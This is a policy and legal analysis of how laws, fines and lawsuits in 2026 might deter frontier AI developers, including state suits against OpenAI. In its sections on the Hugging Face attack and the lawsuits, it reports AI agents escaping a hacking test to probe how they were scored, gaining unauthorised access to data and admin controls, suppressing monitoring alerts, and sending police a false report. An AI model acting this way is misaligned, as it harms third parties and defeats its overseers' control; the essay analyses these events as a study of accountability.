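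In the United States, developers can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially hostile to orders that forbid speech before it is published, and they usually treat even a brief loss of speech rights as irreparable harm. A developer that shows its speech claim is likely to succeed has therefore met the hardest part of the injunction test, while someone who fears a disaster still has to prove that the disaster is likely. Whether a model's output counts as protected speech is unsettled. The U.S. Justice Department took xAI's side against Minnesota's law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*), and if the federal government supports such claims, states will find it harder to defend bans.

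Cruise and Waymo had no comparable argument, because driving a car on a freeway isn't speech. Virginia and Oregon seem to have tried to avoid the speech question too. Both accuse Musk's AI companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also treats selling the tool with inadequate safeguards as an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). A judge could then order the companies to keep their promises or improve the safeguards without deciding which images anyone may make. The same approach would suit a model that could help attack a power grid, since an order to secure the model wouldn't restrict its answers to ordinary users.

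## Laws and lawsuits aimed at frontier AI developers

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models hold no permits that regulators could suspend, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written safety rules for them. In 2026 at least eleven American states sued one of these companies, OpenAI, mostly under older laws that apply to any business. None of these suits has reached judgment, so the only evidence of deterrence so far is what developers have done while the suits are pending.

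### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new model they release. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

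A developer that breaks one of these duties owes up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act doesn't require developers to compensate people harmed by their models, and it doesn't let officials block a release. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set some penalties for a first violation at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum would have been $100 million.

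A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, roughly OpenAI's rate in late 2026, takes in $1 million in under eleven minutes. In the hypothetical case, if the chance of detection is 30%, the state would need to prove 667 violations to deter the firm. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a developer that ignores its framework for a year has committed one violation or 365. Even 365 violations would mean an expected penalty of only about $110 million.

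The act's supporters rely on more than the fine. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to implement the act, explains that the act is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies. That evidence could also help officials detect violations of other laws. But developers have to report very little. A catastrophic risk under the act means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a developer loses control of a model, it generally has to report the event only if someone dies or is hurt, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Many near misses would not qualify. Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

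### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour.

The law firm Faegre Drinker reported in June 2026 that the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, the first American law to require frontier developers to have a third party audit their safety practices. The governor planned to sign it, and by November Ziosi and colleagues counted Illinois among the states with a framework modeled on California's. Independent audits address the low chance of detection, which is SB 53's main weakness after its small fines. As in Gujarat, though, their effectiveness depends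 largely on who selects and pays the auditor.

These laws may not last, because Congress can override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but lawsuits can pressure states to back down. Colorado's governor signed a much narrower version of that state's AI law in May 2026 after federal litigation, according to Faegre Drinker. SB 53 was still in force in November, but a developer deciding how closely to follow its own framework might reasonably give the penalty less weight because the law might not survive.

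Pre-emption is a smaller threat to the lawsuits against OpenAI than to laws written specifically for AI, because consumer-protection and nuisance laws cover every industry. The president's order also told officials to exempt child-safety laws from the federal statute they were to propose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has promised "no liability shield" for AI's safety risks, according to *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

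### Fines and recalls under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a much higher maximum. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026. For the $50 billion company, 3% is $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

If the firm has a 30% chance of being caught and would then certainly be fined the maximum $1.5 billion, its expected fine is $450 million, enough to make it buy the $200 million precaution. The Commission would have to impose at least 44% of the maximum for the precaution to be worth buying. Europe's largest privacy fine, Meta's €1.2 billion, was only a little more than a quarter of what the GDPR allowed. But the Commission should be able to collect fines more easily than Ireland's regulator, because an appeal to the EU's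 courts does not automatically suspend payment.

The Commission can also test a model and ask its developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks the same fine. The Commission doesn't first have to convince a judge that a disaster is likely, which an American plaintiff usually must do to get an order before trial. However, the act generally exempts testing done before a model goes on the market, and the best-known loss of control so far happened during a test.

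| Law | Maximum per violation | Time the $50 billion company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue | 11 days |
| California, unfair competition law | $2,500 | 1.6 seconds |
| Florida, consumer-protection law | $10,000 | 6 seconds |

### The attack on Hugging Face

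In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to a complaint the California Department of Justice later filed. Boone reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

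OpenAI had run the models without the filters that stop its public products from helping with dangerous hacking. Testers often do this to measure what a model can do, but it leaves the test environment as the main protection. In an August 4 letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that this environment was secure. According to the Iowa Attorney General's announcement, fourteen other states joined the letter, which demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show they were under control. The letter was a warning, with no penalty for ignoring it.

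The attack resembles the near misses that Gabriel Weil wants courts to punish, and it was not the only incident. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and agents had also gained access to a foreign government's health data and administrator controls on OpenAI's own systems.

The new AI laws don't fit the attack well. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 didn't require it to report the attack, since nobody was injured and the agents were taking a hacking test. Its argument would be weaker if its published framework promised safeguards it hadn't used.

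### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. California's DMV had taken 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits.

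The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition law and its nuisance statute, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict controls on its tests while ignoring its own policies. A public nuisance is a condition that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or rights of a whole community. A nuisance claim suits harm spread across many people because the state can sue without proving each person's loss. In the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

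A nuisance suit aims to remove the danger, a remedy called abatement. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Those profits may be hard to find because OpenAI still spends more than it earns and the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. The ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than giving up profits, particularly if they slowed its testing.

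Local governments in California have won money this way before, but slowly. They sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to clean up old houses. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. AI developers would release several generations of models in nineteen years, so an order against OpenAI would have to come much sooner to affect the models Bonta is worried about.

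OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also listed OpenAI's steps since the attack, including stronger safeguards, technical reports, and a framework for recognizing when agents act against instructions. His complaint has some merit, because an order against one developer in a race must carry a larger penalty than a rule that applies to all of them.

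### The suits over ChatGPT

On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) treats ChatGPT as a defective and deceptively marketed product. It blames the chatbot for encouraging suicide and violence, and for harms that are harder to trace to a single victim, such as weaker thinking skills and false information. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same lawyers helped write. Texas also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

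These suits began over a chatbot's effect on its users, but some of the states now want to control how OpenAI develops models. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without a third party's approval (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). Some of the October suits seek to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*). The table lists the main demands, using Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) for the October suits.

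| Plaintiff | Money | Changes for users | Limits on developing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1 | Up to $10,000 per violation, and damages, including triple and punitive damages | Parental consent before collecting children's data; honest warnings | Third-party approval for new models |
| Iowa, October 14 | Up to $40,000 per violation, and repayment to consumers | Deletion of residents' data | No new tests of advanced models until a third party verifies the safeguards |
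| Nebraska, October 14 | $50,000 per violation of a law protecting minors online | Age checks and parental controls | None reported |
| Idaho, October 14 | $5,000 per violation | Changes to ChatGPT | No release or testing outside secure environments; reports of incidents |
| Four nonprofits, November 12 | None | None | An injunction against five developers |
| California, November 16 | Civil penalties and surrender of profits | None reported | Court-ordered changes in practices |

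The demands in the last column would do the most to prevent a rare disaster, but they are the hardest to win. A judge would have to decide that selling a misleading chatbot in Iowa justifies halting tests in San Francisco. The states' argument would be stronger if they could connect the order to something OpenAI had told consumers about those tests.

### How a court counts violations

The state laws set a maximum penalty for each violation, so the total a developer could face depends on what a court counts as a violation. According to the Florida complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. The table uses the lowest numbers that fit those descriptions, along with an invented number of advertisements.

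| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum in Florida | Time the $50 billion company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading advertisement | 50 | $500,000 | 5 minutes |
| A user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million | A day and a half |
| Any user | 2 million | $20 billion | Nearly 5 months |

The range of possible penalties in California is even wider. At $2,500 per violation, the 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. If a judge decided that OpenAI had misled 10 million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $25 billion.

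Judges in California have sometimes imposed a separate penalty for each misleading communication. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, a judge counted about 275,000 such communications and charged $1,250 for each, a total of $344 million. An appeals court reduced it to $302 million in 2022. A similar count against an AI developer would require records of who saw which safety claim, and OpenAI logs the activity of its millions of account holders.

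OpenAI's directors can't know which method a judge would choose, so they probably pay more attention to what similar companies have paid. In August 2026 Meta settled states' claims that its social networks harmed children, for $16.7 billion according to the Chat GPT Is Eating the World post or $18 billion according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Either figure is more than three times Facebook's penalty from the FTC and equals about four months of OpenAI's revenue, at $50 billion a year. A settlement of that size is a far more convincing threat than any fine under SB 53.

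Meta faced a larger coalition, though, with 42 attorneys general taking part in the 2023 litigation, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states waited almost three years for the money, and Meta was also very profitable. Chat GPT Is Eating the World counts about 80 injury and state suits and 29 copyright suits against OpenAI, and suggests that one or two large losses could make bankruptcy a serious possibility. The Florida complaint puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion, but that is not cash, and it would fall if courts began awarding tens of billions of dollars. If huge chatbot claims use up OpenAI's assets, the threat of being sued over a disaster may deter it less.

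### Suing the chief executive

Florida and Texas also sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Florida alleges that he personally chose which features went into ChatGPT and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. Limited liability protects a company's shareholders, but it doesn't protect an executive from responsibility for wrongs he personally took part in.

Personal liability partly gets around the judgment-proof problem, because an executive who expects to lose his own money has another reason to refuse a risky release. But companies usually pay their executives' legal costs, buy insurance for them and often cover settlements, so Altman's personal loss may be small. A prison sentence is harder to shift to the company. Florida's statewide prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State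 University in 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Nobody has announced charges against OpenAI or Altman, and connecting an executive's decision to one user's crime would be difficult.

Altman's own words may make the civil cases easier. Florida can collect its penalty if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman's remark to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark isn't an admission of any particular wrong, but a jury might take it as evidence that he understood the risks.

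### The nonprofits' suit

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed the suit with the broadest demand, which is to block further development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the plaintiffs cite an Anthropic model that sent Philadelphia police a false report, and agents that got past a paywall to Georgia's vote-count data.

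Because the suit covers five rivals, it avoids OpenAI's objection about being singled out. It is also in state court, so the federal rule on standing doesn't apply. But California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by spending money to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. A group that teaches parents about AI might qualify if it can show what the developers' conduct cost it.

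The plaintiffs would then have to persuade a judge to halt an industry over a danger that has mostly produced near misses. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers doubted anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. A private plaintiff can't collect penalties under this law, so the defendants would lose little besides legal fees if the judge refused the injunction. A narrower request, such as independent checks on the isolation of test environments, would have a better chance and might still prevent another attack like July's.

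### What developers did before any judgment

OpenAI made several changes after July without a court order. It shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. When Florida asked for its ban on new models, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable ones the week before. In October, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, OpenAI reported that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR's researchers had found that OpenAI was not monitoring those runs when they began testing its systems.

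Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had also slowed down, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

The timing of OpenAI's changes is consistent with legal pressure. Florida had sued in June, fifteen states had sent their warning in August, and California was investigating. But the attack had also embarrassed OpenAI in front of its customers. Companies that run OpenAI's agents on their own computers could see that the same thing might happen to them, so harm to a third party worried paying customers too. Florida's motion can't have caused the training pause, because Florida filed it after the pause began, but the states had already been demanding limits on testing for weeks.

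SB 53's fines probably had little to do with any of this. If shelving a model for a month costs a company with $50 billion in annual revenue 2% of that month's revenue, it loses about $83 million, or 83 times the maximum fine for one violation. Avoiding a settlement as large as Meta's would justify that loss, but Meta's settlement concerned children on social networks. OpenAI's new parental controls and its version of ChatGPT for teenagers match that legal threat more closely than its monitoring of training runs does.

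Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to the law. No state had sued the company, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The nonprofits had sued it 18 days earlier, but on claims they may well lose. Anthropic might have been reacting to OpenAI's legal trouble, which would be general deterrence, or it might have thought the delay was right. Comparing states showed how biometric laws affected Sony and Google, but it doesn't help here because a developer trains one model for the whole world.

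Investors also give developers reasons both to be careful and to hurry. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, eleven days before Amodei's announcement. American securities law makes a company liable to buyers if its prospectus misstates or leaves out something important, so a developer that advertises careful safety practices to investors has reason to follow them. Florida's suit came weeks before OpenAI's planned share offering, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, so prospective buyers would have learned of the legal risk. But shareholders also lose money when a rival releases a better model first.

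The companies' stated reasons don't settle the matter either. Neither Jain nor Amodei credited a lawsuit, but opposing lawyers could have used such a statement against their companies. Of these changes, OpenAI's wider monitoring is the most likely to be an effect of enforcement, because it addresses what the states had demanded and is a much smaller concession than giving up a model.

### When safety warnings become evidence

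Downing reports that Florida's motion to restrict new models used OpenAI's own safety warnings as evidence. Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report it published a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. He was entitled to use them, but developers may conclude that they would be safer publishing less.

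OpenAI was still publishing as of November, and it released both documents after Florida had sued it and while California was investigating. It was less open in private, if Bonta is right that it answered his subpoenas with mostly public material. A company might publish general research about AI risks because that can improve its reputation, but withhold details of its own incidents because those would help a court count violations. SB 53 could counter this by requiring developers to report near misses, with a penalty for concealment much larger than $1 million and a smaller one for incidents they report promptly.
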